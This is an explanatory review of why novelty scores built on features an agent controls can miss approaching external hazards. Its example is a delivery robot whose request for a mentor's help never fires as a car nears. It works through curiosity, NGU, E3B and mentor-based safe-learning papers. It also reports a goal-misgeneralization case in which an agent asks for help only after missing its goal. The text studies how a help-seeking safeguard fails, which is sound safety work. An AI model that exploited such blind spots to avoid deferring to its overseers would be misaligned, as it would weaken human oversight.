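# Why novelty scores based on what an agent can control miss approaching external hazards

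## How an agent decides to ask for help, and what it measures

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions, receives rewards and adjusts its choices to earn more of them. Some agents act alone in familiar situations but ask for help in unfamiliar ones from a mentor, a person or trusted system that tells them which action to take. To decide when to ask, such an agent needs a measure of how unfamiliar its present situation is. A common choice is the distance between a short numerical description of the present situation and stored descriptions of past ones. This distance reflects only what the descriptions contain. If they cover only what the agent's own actions change, the distance may not increase when a car approaches, and the agent may then ask for help late or not at all.

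Asking for help matters most when nobody can undo a mistake. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all learning algorithms with formal guarantees work by trying out every kind of behaviour. That is sensible only if good performance later can make up for early errors, which is not the case when a car crashes. Their simplest illustration, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, gives the agent two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell from past experience which is which, but a mentor who knows can tell it, so it does not have to find out by trying one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, list irreversibility among five constraints that affect robots far more than agents that operate a computer.

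A mentor's time is limited, so an agent that asks for help at every step is of little use. Plaut and colleagues require that, over time, the agent's results approach the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. They prove that an algorithm can meet both requirements, even when the agent never sees the same state twice. Besides some standard conditions from learning theory, they assume that the mentor's advice for one state is nearly as safe in nearby states, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between them. They call this local generalization.

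The agent asks for help when its distance to the nearest relevant state on which the mentor has already advised is too large, so its decision depends on how distance is defined. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, though, a description that recorded size as a plain number would treat two very different cases as close. The proof assumes that the agent can somehow obtain the distance, and leaves open how to build a description in which close states are similarly dangerous.

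### From camera image to request

Suppose a small delivery robot carries groceries along the pavements of one neighbourhood. At each moment it receives an observation, which is a camera image. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and most of them differ between two pictures of the same corner taken an hour apart because the light has changed. The robot would therefore learn very little from comparing pixels directly, so it first uses an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns an observation into a short list of numbers called features.

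Suppose the encoder produces only two features, the robot's distance from the kerb and the slope of the pavement, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot has stored the features of places it already knows how to handle, including (0.50, 0.10). Its novelty score is the distance from its current features to the nearest stored pair, which measures how unlike past experience the present situation is. This is a form of distance-based uncertainty. The robot asks the mentor when the score exceeds the asking threshold, set here at 0.30. On the first street it reads (0.52, 0.11), about 0.02 from the stored pair, so it drives on. Round the corner it meets a steep ramp and reads (0.50, 0.80), which is 0.70 from the nearest stored pair, so it asks.

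A lower threshold causes more false alarms, in which the robot asks for help with situations it could have handled safely, while a higher one saves the mentor's time at some risk. Changing the threshold doesn't help the robot detect anything its features omit. The two features here contain nothing about traffic, so an empty street and the same street with a truck approaching the robot both produce (0.52, 0.11). Researchers use the term aliasing for cases where two different situations get the same features. Real encoders produce dozens or hundreds of features, and nobody labels them, so a designer can't read down the list and notice that traffic is missing.

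Some mentor schemes don't use feature distance. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that yields to a mentor whenever its predicted future reward drops below a fixed level. The paper defines the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that can single it out.

### The screen that is always new

The idea of deliberately leaving things out of a novelty score comes from research on exploration, which does not involve mentors. Many tasks give no reward until the end. An agent in a maze may wander for thousands of steps before it finds the exit, and until then it has no reward to learn from. Exploration researchers add a reward for novelty so that the agent keeps moving into unfamiliar parts of the maze.

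Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe how a novelty reward can go wrong. An agent watching white noise on a television keeps earning the reward, because every frame is new and the agent can never learn to predict the next one. They take the television example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and add another, leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict the position of each leaf will keep failing, so it will keep watching.

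Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, attribute the problem to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. More data would remove the agent's uncertainty about the maze's layout, but not the randomness of the television. A score that does not distinguish between the two steers the agent to the television. Hou, An and Du call robust exploration amid such noise an open problem. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, still lists agents getting stuck in front of a noise source among the failures of curiosity based on prediction error.

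False novelty wastes an exploring agent's training time, and it would also waste the time of a mentor whom an agent can ask for help. A mentor would soon stop paying attention to a delivery robot that asked for help whenever the trees moved. A score that ignores leaves and static is therefore attractive in both settings, and a designer might understandably carry it over from one to the other.

### Guessing the action

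Pathak and colleagues get such a score by changing what the encoder learns. They train an inverse-dynamics model, a network that predicts which action the agent took from the observations before and after it. In one of their test environments, a maze built on the video game Doom, the agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. If a wall has shifted left between one frame and the next, the agent probably turned right. Training penalizes only wrong predictions of the action, so it pushes the encoder to keep the position of the wall but not a flickering light. Features learned this way, called controllable features, tend to describe only what the agent's actions change.

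A second network then predicts the next features from the current ones and the chosen action, and the size of its error is the curiosity reward. Like the delivery robot's score, this reward measures novelty, but as distance from a prediction instead of from a memory. Anything the encoder leaves out of the features cannot affect either score.

Here, something counts as "controllable" if the agent's actions leave a visible trace on it, even if the agent cannot steer it. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, tests the remote-control case in environments where one particular action refills part of the picture with random content. The agent decides when the picture changes but not what appears. Keeping that region helps an inverse-dynamics model, because a new pattern reveals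 which action the agent took.

### Where a hazard falls

Pathak and colleagues divide the things that can change an agent's observations into three groups: things the agent controls, such as its own position; things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by another agent; and things it can't control and that don't affect it, such as moving leaves. They write that a good feature space for curiosity should model the first two groups and be unaffected by the third.

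It is not clear that training makes the network represent a vehicle that can affect the agent but that the agent cannot influence. Pathak and colleagues say in their introduction that the network has no incentive to represent what does not affect the agent, which would not rule out the vehicle. But their description of the method says that the features have no incentive to encode anything the agent's actions do not influence, which covers the vehicle as well as the leaves. The second statement matches the task the network performs, since a vehicle the agent cannot influence usually gives no clue to what the agent just did.

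A vehicle of this sort is an external hazard, meaning something that can harm the agent but whose course the agent cannot change. The agent may still be able to avoid the collision. A pedestrian cannot steer a truck but can step back onto the kerb, and the delivery robot can stop before it crosses. Asking the mentor would be pointless if the collision were certain. The agent often has only a few seconds in which it can escape, so the last useful moment to ask is the latest one that still gives the mentor time to answer and the agent time to act.

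### The standing of the claim

This failure is inferred from two lines of research that have been documented separately. Exploration research shows that inverse-dynamics features can omit things the agent does not influence, and research on asking for help uses distances between features to trigger requests. A literature search up to December 2026 found no published system that combines the two, though it may have missed one, and nobody appears to have observed the complete failure.

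The evidence for the omission is direct but small in scale. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, used images of 12 by 12 pixels with a patch in one corner that took one of two values. The patch determined which action would earn the reward, but no action could change the patch, which is what "exogenous" means in the title. Pendharkar trained encoders on several tasks and then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the patch's value from their features, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 52 per cent of the time after inverse-dynamics training on random actions, and every time with an encoder that had learned to reconstruct the whole image. The inverse-dynamics features still carried plenty of other information, so the encoder had dropped the patch specifically rather than failed in general. The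 same training kept the patch's value when the agent's actions depended on it, because the value then helped predict the action. However, the patch changed at random from step to step, whereas a car moves smoothly, and the experiment did not include a mentor.

Plaut and colleagues provide a theory of asking for help, and *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, provides a working version. One of its methods trains a network to pull the features of familiar observations towards a fixed centre. It treats an observation far from that centre as anomalous, and the expert takes over when the distance passes a threshold.

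Several systems come near the combination from one direction or the other:

- *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes an exploration method that scores novelty by the average distance to the 16 nearest of 2,048 stored feature lists, with an encoder that learns partly from an inverse-dynamics task. This is distance-based uncertainty very much like the delivery robot's, but the score serves as a reward and no mentor exists.
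- *NBDI* (2025) applies a threshold to the curiosity score of Pathak and colleagues, at the top 1 per cent of prediction errors. Crossing it marks a point at which to end one learned skill and choose another.
- Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, do use a novelty score from exploration research to decide when a student agent should ask a teacher. Their score comes from random network distillation, which measures how badly one network imitates another, fixed network with random weights. It involves no guessing of actions.
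- Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, compare present features with stored ones to decide whether to reuse old advice. Their encoder learns to predict a teacher's action from the 16 most recent states, and new advice arrives at a fixed rate, whether or not the agent needs it.

The closest observed example of the whole failure comes from a video game. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, where a character runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask an expert for its next action. When it asked based on uncertainty about its own action, it made most requests at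 the wall, after it had already missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly score of the kind in *YRC-Bench*, computed on the agent's internal features. With this score the agent asked throughout the level, but its requests had no visible connection with the coin, and the method did about as well as asking at random.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate program on the test levels themselves to choose when to ask for help. Given the raw images, it asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. Given only the agent's features, it asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin in view and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features do not represent the coin at all. Those features came from training on reward, without an inverse-dynamics model, and the coin is a goal rather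 than a hazard like the truck. The experiment therefore supports only the second half of the deduction, that a distance score cannot prompt a request about something its features omit. Evidence for the first half has to come from work like Pendharkar's.

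## Why training on the agent's own actions leaves hazards out

Until a collision happens, an approaching car's position usually doesn't help an inverse-dynamics model infer the agent's action.

### One training step

Each training example consists of an observation s, the action a that the agent then took, and the next observation s′. The encoder, written φ, turns the two observations into two lists of features, φ(s) and φ(s′). A further part of the network receives both lists and gives a probability p to every action the agent could have taken. When the possible actions form a short list, as in the Doom maze, Pathak and colleagues train the network by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the inverse-dynamics loss

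loss = −log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′)).

The loss is zero if the network gives the true action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose the Doom agent has just turned right, and the untrained network gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25. The loss is −log 0.25, about 1.39. The training program then shifts each weight in the encoder and in the part that guesses the action slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Given the same example again, the network might give "turn right" a probability of 0.40, for a loss of 0.92. Over many thousands of such steps, the encoder learns to pass on whatever information distinguishes one action from another. If the action is a quantity such as a speed, the loss is usually the squared difference between the guess and the true value.

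In the curiosity system, only the loss for predicting the agent's own actions trains the encoder. The second network, which predicts the next features, has its own loss, but Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Sensorimotor World Models* that this loss adjusts only the predicting network and treats the features as fixed targets. It therefore cannot make the encoder represent a car it has left out.

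### A robot crossing a road

Let x be the delivery robot's distance from the kerb as it crosses a road, and h its distance from an approaching car, both in metres. At each step the robot moves forward by a, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 metre, and the car comes 2 metres closer:

x′ = x + a

h′ = h − 2

Suppose the robot is 1 metre out, the car is 20 metres away, and the robot moves half a metre. Afterwards x is 1.5 and h is 18. Subtracting the two values of x gives the action, a = x′ − x = 0.5. The two values of h differ by 2 whatever the robot does. If the robot picks its three actions equally often and independently of the car, the lowest loss possible with each choice of features is as follows.

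| Features | Clue to the action | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| h only | none, as h always falls by 2 | log 3, about 1.10 |
| x only | x′ − x equals the action | 0 |
| x and h | x′ − x equals the action | 0 |

Adding x to h removes the whole loss, whereas adding h to x removes nothing, because nothing remains to remove.

Information theory has a compact way to put this. The mutual information between two quantities measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. The conditional version measures the reduction that is left for someone who already knows some third thing. Here the conditional mutual information between the action and the car's distance, given the robot's positions, is zero:

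I(a; h, h′ | x, x′) = 0.

Someone who knows where the robot was before and after the step learns nothing more about the robot's action by also knowing where the car was.

This still holds if the wheels slip at random. The difference x′ − x then no longer gives the action exactly, but the car's distance cannot reduce the remaining uncertainty, as long as neither the slipping nor the robot's choice of action depends on the car. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this form in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. They divide the state of the world into a part that the agent controls or that affects its control, and an exogenous part that never interacts with the first. If the agent chooses its actions without regard to the exogenous part, the best possible guess at an action is the same whatever the exogenous part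 is doing. The car fits their definition of exogenous only as long as it never touches the robot.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (October 2026) proves a theorem about what the loss does protect. The paper covers linear systems and JEPAs, which are networks that predict future features instead of future images. The theorem is that if a linear model recovers the actions perfectly from the first and last observations of a short stretch, the encoder must have kept every direction in which the actions can move the system within that stretch. In the road example, no sequence of actions can change anything but x, so the guarantee covers x but not h.

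### When the car makes contact

The car's distance helps identify the robot's action if a collision can move the robot. Suppose that a car within 2 metres hits the robot during the next step and pushes it half a metre further across the road. A robot that has moved 1 metre may have driven the whole way, or driven half a metre and been hit. The positions alone no longer determine which action it took, but the positions together with h do. The conditional mutual information is now above zero, so training favours keeping some information about the car.

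Adding h helps little if collisions are rare. If they occur in one of every 10,000 steps, adding h can lower the average loss by at most about 0.0007, compared with the 1.10 that x accounts for. If the training data contain no collisions, adding h doesn't lower the loss at all. Frequent collisions are unlikely in training, because a designer who wants the robot to ask for help so that it never gets hit is unlikely to let it be hit often.

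The action must also have an observable effect. If the impact throws the robot 10 metres whether or not its wheels were turning, no feature could reveal which action the robot chose, so knowing the car's distance would not help to guess it.

Even with many collisions in the training data, the encoder would learn little about an approaching car. To explain the shove, it only needs to record whether the car was within 2 metres at the start of the step. An encoder that recorded only this would reach the same loss as one that recorded the full distance, but it would give the same features to a car at 20 metres and a car at 10.

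### A vehicle the designers wanted to keep

Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to cover an approaching vehicle. In the road model, however, their loss gives no reward for representing the vehicle while it approaches, and only a small one once there have been impacts. The loss contains no term for harm, and the vehicle affects it only by making the agent's own action harder to identify. The encoder does receive enough information to show that something is moving and in which direction, since its input includes the current video frame and the previous three.

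A year later three of the four authors took up the matter again with colleagues from OpenAI and Edinburgh. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, list three properties that features for curiosity should have. They should be stable, meaning that they don't shift while the agent is learning from them, compact, and sufficient, meaning that they contain all the important information. The study rates four kinds of features on these properties:

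| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network, never trained | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |

Inverse dynamics gets a "Maybe" because its features may not represent "important aspects of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect". An oncoming vehicle is a clear example.

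Inverse-dynamics features nevertheless worked well in practice. With no reward from the game, agents driven by curiosity based on these features scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Many of those games are full of enemies that the player doesn't control, but the result doesn't show that the features represent them. In this study, the part of the agent that chooses actions works directly from the pixels, and the features only supply its reward, so the agent can dodge an enemy that is missing from them. A novelty score that decides when to ask for help has no such separate access to the image unless the designer provides it.

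### The traffic light

Burda and colleagues rated the features by judgement. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) replaced the "Maybe" with a proof. They call features sufficient if, whenever two states have the same features, each action has the same value in both. An action's value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. They call a training objective sufficient only if every set of features that scores best on it is sufficient. Their version of the inverse-dynamics objective is the mutual information between the action and the later features, given the present ones.

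Proposition 3 in the paper states that this objective is not sufficient for all reward functions. The proof is a counterexample. *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (Rakelly, 2022), a summary for a wider audience, presents it as a car approaching a traffic light. The car earns the reward by stopping at a red light or going at a green one. Suppose an encoder leaves out the colour, so that "approaching a red light" and "approaching a green light" have the same features, which is called aliasing. The features before and after the step still show whether the car stopped or went, so the encoder scores as well as any encoder can, even though its features don't show which action earns the reward.

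Rakelly and colleagues checked the example by exact calculation. For each possible grouping of its states, they computed the objective and found the best behaviour the grouping allows. The best obtainable return was 0.5 with the two critical states merged and 1.0 with them kept apart. The return halves in this small example because the merged state leaves two equally good guesses. With a real hazard, the loss could be far greater or far smaller.

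The second half of the proposition shows that requiring the features to predict the reward as well does not ensure that they include the colour of the light, even though the colour matters for reward. The features would only have to predict the present reward, which is the same whether the light ahead is red or green because the car has not yet done anything right or wrong. Similarly, the crossing robot's present reward is the same whether a car is 20 metres or 10 metres away, so features without h predict it perfectly. A penalty for collisions would enter the prediction only at the collision.

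An agent with a mentor does worse than chance as a result. Suppose it asks for help at a green light and stores the advice "go" with the features it computed there. At a red light it computes the same features, finds a distance of zero to the stored case, and goes without asking.

Rakelly and colleagues assume that the data cover every state and that the networks can represent any distribution exactly, so the failure doesn't come from too little data or too small a network. But the proposition shows only that the failure can happen, because an encoder that keeps the colour of the light reaches the same best score as one that discards it.

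### Same pictures, different controls

Ivashkov and colleagues provide the most vivid demonstration that features follow the controls. Their subject is world models, networks that learn to predict how a situation will change if the agent acts in a given way. Such a network can cheat if it predicts features that it also gets to define: it can give every image the same features, after which prediction is trivially perfect. To prevent this collapse, they add the inverse-dynamics loss to the prediction loss:

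total loss = prediction loss + λ × inverse-dynamics loss,

where the number λ sets the weight of the second term. Identical features would make it impossible to recover the action, so the encoder has to keep something.

Their first test world is a white square of 64 by 64 pixels with coloured dots on it. The encoder produces 64 features, and the question is how many independent directions of variation those features really contain. With one dot that the agent moves up, down and sideways, the answer was two. Ivashkov and colleagues then varied the set-up:

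- Two dots that the agent moves separately gave four directions.
- Two dots that the agent can only move together gave two.
- One dot under the agent's control and one that moves at random also gave two, so the encoder had left out the position of the random dot.
- A mixture with six controllable quantities and one random dot gave six.

The second test uses the same pictures throughout and changes only the record of actions. In every version, a lopsided triangle slides and turns at random. The network receives both the sliding and the turning as actions in one version, only the sliding in another, and neither in a third. After training, Ivashkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a separate network to redraw the picture from its features, to show what the features contained. When both movements counted as actions, the redrawn triangle was sharp and pointed the right way. When only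 sliding counted, the redrawn picture showed a round blur in the right place, an average over all the directions the triangle might have been pointing. With no actions, the features collapsed and every redrawn picture was the same smear.

This evidence doesn't fully cover the approaching car. The encoder dropped the random dot because it gave no clue to the action and because its next position was unpredictable, so keeping it would have raised the prediction loss. The second reason doesn't apply to a car moving at a known, steady speed, and Ivashkov and colleagues did not test a distractor that moves steadily. If speeds vary, the encoder might drop the car too, since it works from single images, which show where a car is but not how fast it is going.

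One of their larger tasks, Push-T, involves contact, because the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The features included the block's position and orientation, which a small network could recover from them with R² values of 0.98 and 0.88 (1 is perfect). The block moves only when the agent pushes it, so it counts as controllable, unlike an oncoming car. The data also came from expert demonstrations, in which the choice of action depends on where the block is, and that alone may have helped keep the block in the features.

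Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that some later task needs, but consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That seems fair for planning how to move a block. *CF-JEPA* (2026), a later system, uses the same inverse-dynamics loss to divide its features into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part, instead of only to select which information to keep.

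### Features that keep the car by accident

In the road model, an encoder that keeps both x and h reaches a loss of zero, just like one that keeps x alone, so the loss doesn't favor either keeping or removing the car. Lamb and colleagues note that an encoder could even pass on the entire observation unchanged and still allow the best possible guess at the action. To remove the excess information, they add an information bottleneck, a penalty or restriction on how much information the features may contain. Rakelly and colleagues also needed a bottleneck. In their experiments, they tightened it as far as they could without making the guesses at the action worse, to find the smallest sufficient set of features.

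An encoder without a bottleneck may therefore retain traces of a hazard even though it never needed them. Training starts from random weights, and a random network already passes on much of its input. Burda and colleagues found that curiosity based on an untrained network beat the randomly acting agent in 70 per cent of the Atari games, compared with 75 per cent for inverse-dynamics features. Training will overwrite some of that information and may leave the rest.

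A designer can't count on the encoder keeping traces of the car. How much it keeps depends on the network's size, its starting weights and the length of training, none of which anyone chose with the car in mind. Pendharkar's encoder, which lost the patch in the corner of the image, shows that the traces can vanish almost completely.

### Data from a driver who brakes

In the road model, the robot ignores the car when it chooses its actions. A careful driver does not, so in its data the car's distance can be a clue to which action was chosen. Suppose the robot can stay or go, and its wheels slip on one in five attempts to go, leaving it where it was. If it is equally likely to choose either action, the chance that a motionless robot tried to go is one in six, wherever the car is. Now suppose it goes 95 per cent of the time when the road is clear and stays 95 per cent of the time when a car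 is near. The chance that a motionless robot tried to go is then 79 per cent if the road was clear and 1 per cent if a car was near, so knowing the car's distance makes it much easier to guess which action the robot chose.

This depends on the wheels slipping. If they never slipped, the robot's movement would fully reveal its action, and h would add no information about that action, however attentive the driver. That may be why the experiments disagree. Pendharkar found that the features kept the patch when the agent's actions depended on it. Rakelly and colleagues collected data from a player that always steered towards the fruit in a fruit-catching game, and the features could still leave the fruit out. Their bottleneck probably contributed, since it removes any information that merely repeats what the movement reveals. Without a bottleneck, a network might well use the fruit or the patch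 simply because it is easier to detect than a small movement.

An agent's actions can also be statistically dependent on something it does not control, when a hidden cause influences both. In rush hour, for instance, there are more cars and the robot's operator is more cautious. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, reproduced this situation in three simulated bodies, adding 12 uncontrollable readings to each one's sensors. To pick out the readings that the agent controls, they used a multi-step inverse model, which guesses an action from observations several steps apart. They scored the selection with F1, which is lowered by both wrong inclusions and wrong omissions and equals 1 when there are none. With no hidden cause, the score was 0.870. When a hidden cause drove both the actions and the 12 readings, the score fell to 0.733, and the model wrongly kept 3.4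 of the 12 on average. When the cause drove only the readings, the score was 0.872.

So even with a strong hidden link, the original method kept fewer than a third of the uncontrollable readings. Liu and colleagues count each one it kept as an error, and they propose letting the agent act at random for a while and keeping only the readings that respond. This method scored 0.949. If one of the readings had been the distance to a car, the new method would have removed it more reliably than the original did.

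A designer could train the encoder on the steps where the agent's mentor is driving. The mentor brakes for cars, so these steps could teach the encoder about them. But the mentor takes over only when the novelty score is high. If the score doesn't respond to cars, the mentor will be driving near one only when something else has raised the score, so few of these steps will involve cars.

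## Why the novelty score stays low as a hazard approaches

A novelty score can't respond to a car that is missing from the features, whatever formula it uses. But the encoder may have kept a faint trace of the car, and some systems add a second signal computed from the raw image. The formula determines whether either is enough to trigger a request.

### The ten nearest memories

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) describes an agent, NGU, that explores Atari games with very rare rewards. Its encoder learns through an inverse-dynamics model. The paper justifies this choice with the example of a busy city with many pedestrians and vehicles, where an agent could otherwise collect novelty rewards without doing anything. That is a good reason to leave vehicles out of an exploration reward, but a delivery robot in the same city has to react to them.

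During an episode, meaning one attempt at the game, NGU stores the features of every observation. At each step it finds the ten stored lists nearest to the present one and turns each distance d into a similarity K, called the kernel:

K = η / (d²/d_m² + η)

Here d_m² is a running average of squared distances to near neighbours, so d/d_m equals 1 at the typical distance, and η is a small constant, 0.001. An exact match has a similarity of 1, and a memory at the typical distance has a similarity of about 0.001. The ten similarities then give the episodic bonus,

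bonus = 1 / (√(K₁ + K₂ + … + K₁₀) + c),

where c, also 0.001, keeps the bonus finite. The sum works like a count of earlier visits. Ten exact matches count as ten visits, and the bonus is 1/(3.162 + 0.001), or about 0.32. With all ten memories at the typical distance, the sum is only about 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the bonus is about 9.9. (The paper's list of settings gives η as 0.0001, which would raise the second figure to about 31 and leave the first unchanged.)

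NGU empties its memory at the start of each episode. A designer who wanted to use the score to trigger requests for advice would have to replace that memory with a lasting record of the states in which the mentor has given advice, because having been in a state a minute ago is no evidence that the agent knows what to do there. With NGU's own memory, the score would even fall as the car came closer, because a robot waiting at the kerb stores nearly the same features at every step. The score would drop from about 1.0 after one step to 0.32 after ten.

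With a memory of mentored states, the score does not change as the car approaches. If the mentor has helped at this kerb ten times when the road was empty, the robot scores 0.32 whether the car is 20, 10 or 4 metres away. A single earlier visit by the mentor lowers the score to about 1.0, even if the other nine memories are at the typical distance.

### A second factor, computed from the raw image

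NGU does not rely on controllable features alone. It multiplies the episodic bonus by a factor based on random network distillation, the measure of how badly one network imitates another, fixed one. Both of these networks take the raw observation as input, so a car can affect the factor even if the encoder has dropped it. The factor, α, is

α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation of the error.

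NGU clips the factor to the range 1 to 5, which means the factor can increase the bonus at most fivefold. The factor reaches 5 only when the imitation error is at least four standard deviations above its average.

| The ten nearest memories | Episodic bonus | With the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| All at distance zero | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| One at zero, nine at the typical distance | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| All at the typical distance | 9.9 | 50 |

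On a road the robot knows well, a car that looks as strange as the system can register raises the score from 0.32 to 1.6. A stretch of pavement with nothing unusual in view scores 9.9 if it is at the typical distance from the robot's memories. If the robot asks when the score exceeds 5, it would ask about the pavement but not the car.

Lowering the threshold below 1.6 would let the strangest cars trigger a request. However, a place whose ten nearest memories all lie at about 16 per cent of the typical distance also scores 1.6, even if the factor doesn't raise its score, so the robot would ask almost everywhere it went. This trade-off arises because the score multiplies the car's contribution by a bonus that is already close to its minimum. A designer could instead give each signal its own threshold, so that a large imitation error could trigger a request by itself.

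The factor α also settles near 1 with experience, because the imitating network trains on everything the agent observes and its error falls as cars become common in the data. This is intended for exploration, since familiar sights are no longer worth seeking out. But a robot may have seen many cars without ever learning from the mentor what to do when one approaches.

### Traces too faint to count

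NGU's features contain more information than the encoder needed to guess the agent's actions. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues examined the features learned on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects keys and opens doors in a maze of rooms. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier to predict facts about the game from the features. The classifier predicted the player's position, the most useful fact for guessing the action, with an error of less than 10 per cent of the position's range. It also identified the current room, which is not needed to guess the action, with an error rate slightly above 20 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for random guessing.

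However, a fact can be readable from the features without adding much to the distance between them. The number of keys the player holds seems to be an example. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave the agent hand-made features that included the number of keys, it tried a different combination of keys and doors in each of three successive episodes. With learned features it did not, and they suspect that the keys changed the features too little for the score to distinguish the situations. The agent picks up the keys itself, so a car it cannot influence could well change the features even less.

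NGU also deliberately ignores small differences. Before it computes the similarities, it subtracts 0.008 from each d²/d_m² and sets negative results to zero. Any distance below about 9 per cent of the typical one therefore counts as an exact match. This stops slight variations from earning rewards, but it would also erase a small difference caused by a car.

### An ellipse instead of neighbours

Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, use a different formula, E3B, with the same type of encoder. It does not look up individual memories. It combines all the feature lists φ₁, φ₂ and so on from the current episode in one matrix C, and scores the present features φ against it:

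bonus = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, where C = φ₁φ₁ᵀ + φ₂φ₂ᵀ + … + λI.

The last term, a small multiple λ of the identity matrix I, ensures that C has an inverse. The earlier features define an ellipse that is long in the directions where they have been large and short in the others. The bonus is high when the present features point in one of the short directions. If each state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the bonus is one divided by the number of visits to the present state (ignoring λ). Researchers still use E3B. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, note that in grid-based navigation tasks its bonus comes close to counting how often the agent has been in each position.

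Suppose there are two features, one for the robot's place at the kerb and one that would respond to a car. The memory holds ten empty roads, each with features (1, 0), and λ is 0.1. Then C has 10.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and another empty road scores 1/10.1, or about 0.10. If a car changed the features to (1, 1), the score would jump to 0.10 + 1/0.1, or about 10.1, because the second feature is 0 for every road in memory. But an encoder that discards information about the car still outputs (1, 0), so the score stays at 0.10.

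E3B handles faint traces better than NGU does. If the car only moves the second feature to 0.3, the score still rises tenfold, from 0.10 to 1.0, because the formula divides by only 0.1. This advantage fades if other weak influences, such as shadows, also change the second feature, because the second entry of C then grows and the car contributes less to the score.

Henaff and colleagues showed how strongly such scores depend on the features in an experiment on MiniHack, a set of tasks in a dungeon game. They kept the scoring rule of NovelD, another exploration method, which rewards the first visit to a state within an episode, and changed only what counted as a state. With the player's position as the state, the agent solved a task that required crossing several rooms but failed one that required using a magical object. With the game's text messages as the state, the results were reversed.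 E3B did well on both types of task, but it did markedly worse when they replaced its inverse-dynamics encoder with a random, untrained one, which suggests that leaving some information out of the features helps the method explore.

### Counting butterflies only when caught

In E3B and NGU, the omission is a by-product of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, a paper from July 2026, write it into the score by hand. In one of their two test worlds, the agent moves on a grid of 10 by 10 cells and catches six butterflies that flutter about at random. The novelty reward depends on a count N of how often the agent has met the same combination of four things: its row, its column, its action and the number of butterflies still alive. The positions of the butterflies are not part of the count.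 The reward is

0.405 × tanh²(1/√(N + 1)),

which is 0.23 for a new combination and 0.004 after 100 visits.

They argue that a random flutter, like television static, contains nothing to learn, so a score meant to measure how much the agent could learn should give no credit for it. The argument is sound for its purpose, but it is about predictability, not danger, so the score would also give no credit for a wasp with the same random flight.

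The count is the same whether a butterfly is in the next cell or the far corner. It changes only when the agent catches one, because the number alive then drops from six to five and the combination may be new. If touching a butterfly were harmful, the score would not change until the moment of harm.

Other parts of the same agent use the butterflies' positions. The network that chooses actions receives them as input, and a separate penalty for unpredictable outcomes uses the full picture. The agent caught an average of 3.47 butterflies per episode, while the best simulated strategy that ignored their positions caught 2.45. As with the curious Atari agents, information that the score omits can still guide the agent's actions. An agent with a mentor might therefore swerve without asking for help, but only if it had already learned to swerve, and the request for help is meant for cases in which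 it has not.

### When advice for an empty road covers a busy one

Plaut and colleagues use a simpler score, the distance from the current state to a single stored state. At each step, a default algorithm proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor advised that same action. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, or if no such state exists, the agent asks the mentor and follows the advice. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

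The threshold depends on the planned number of steps T and on the number n of values that describe a state:

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

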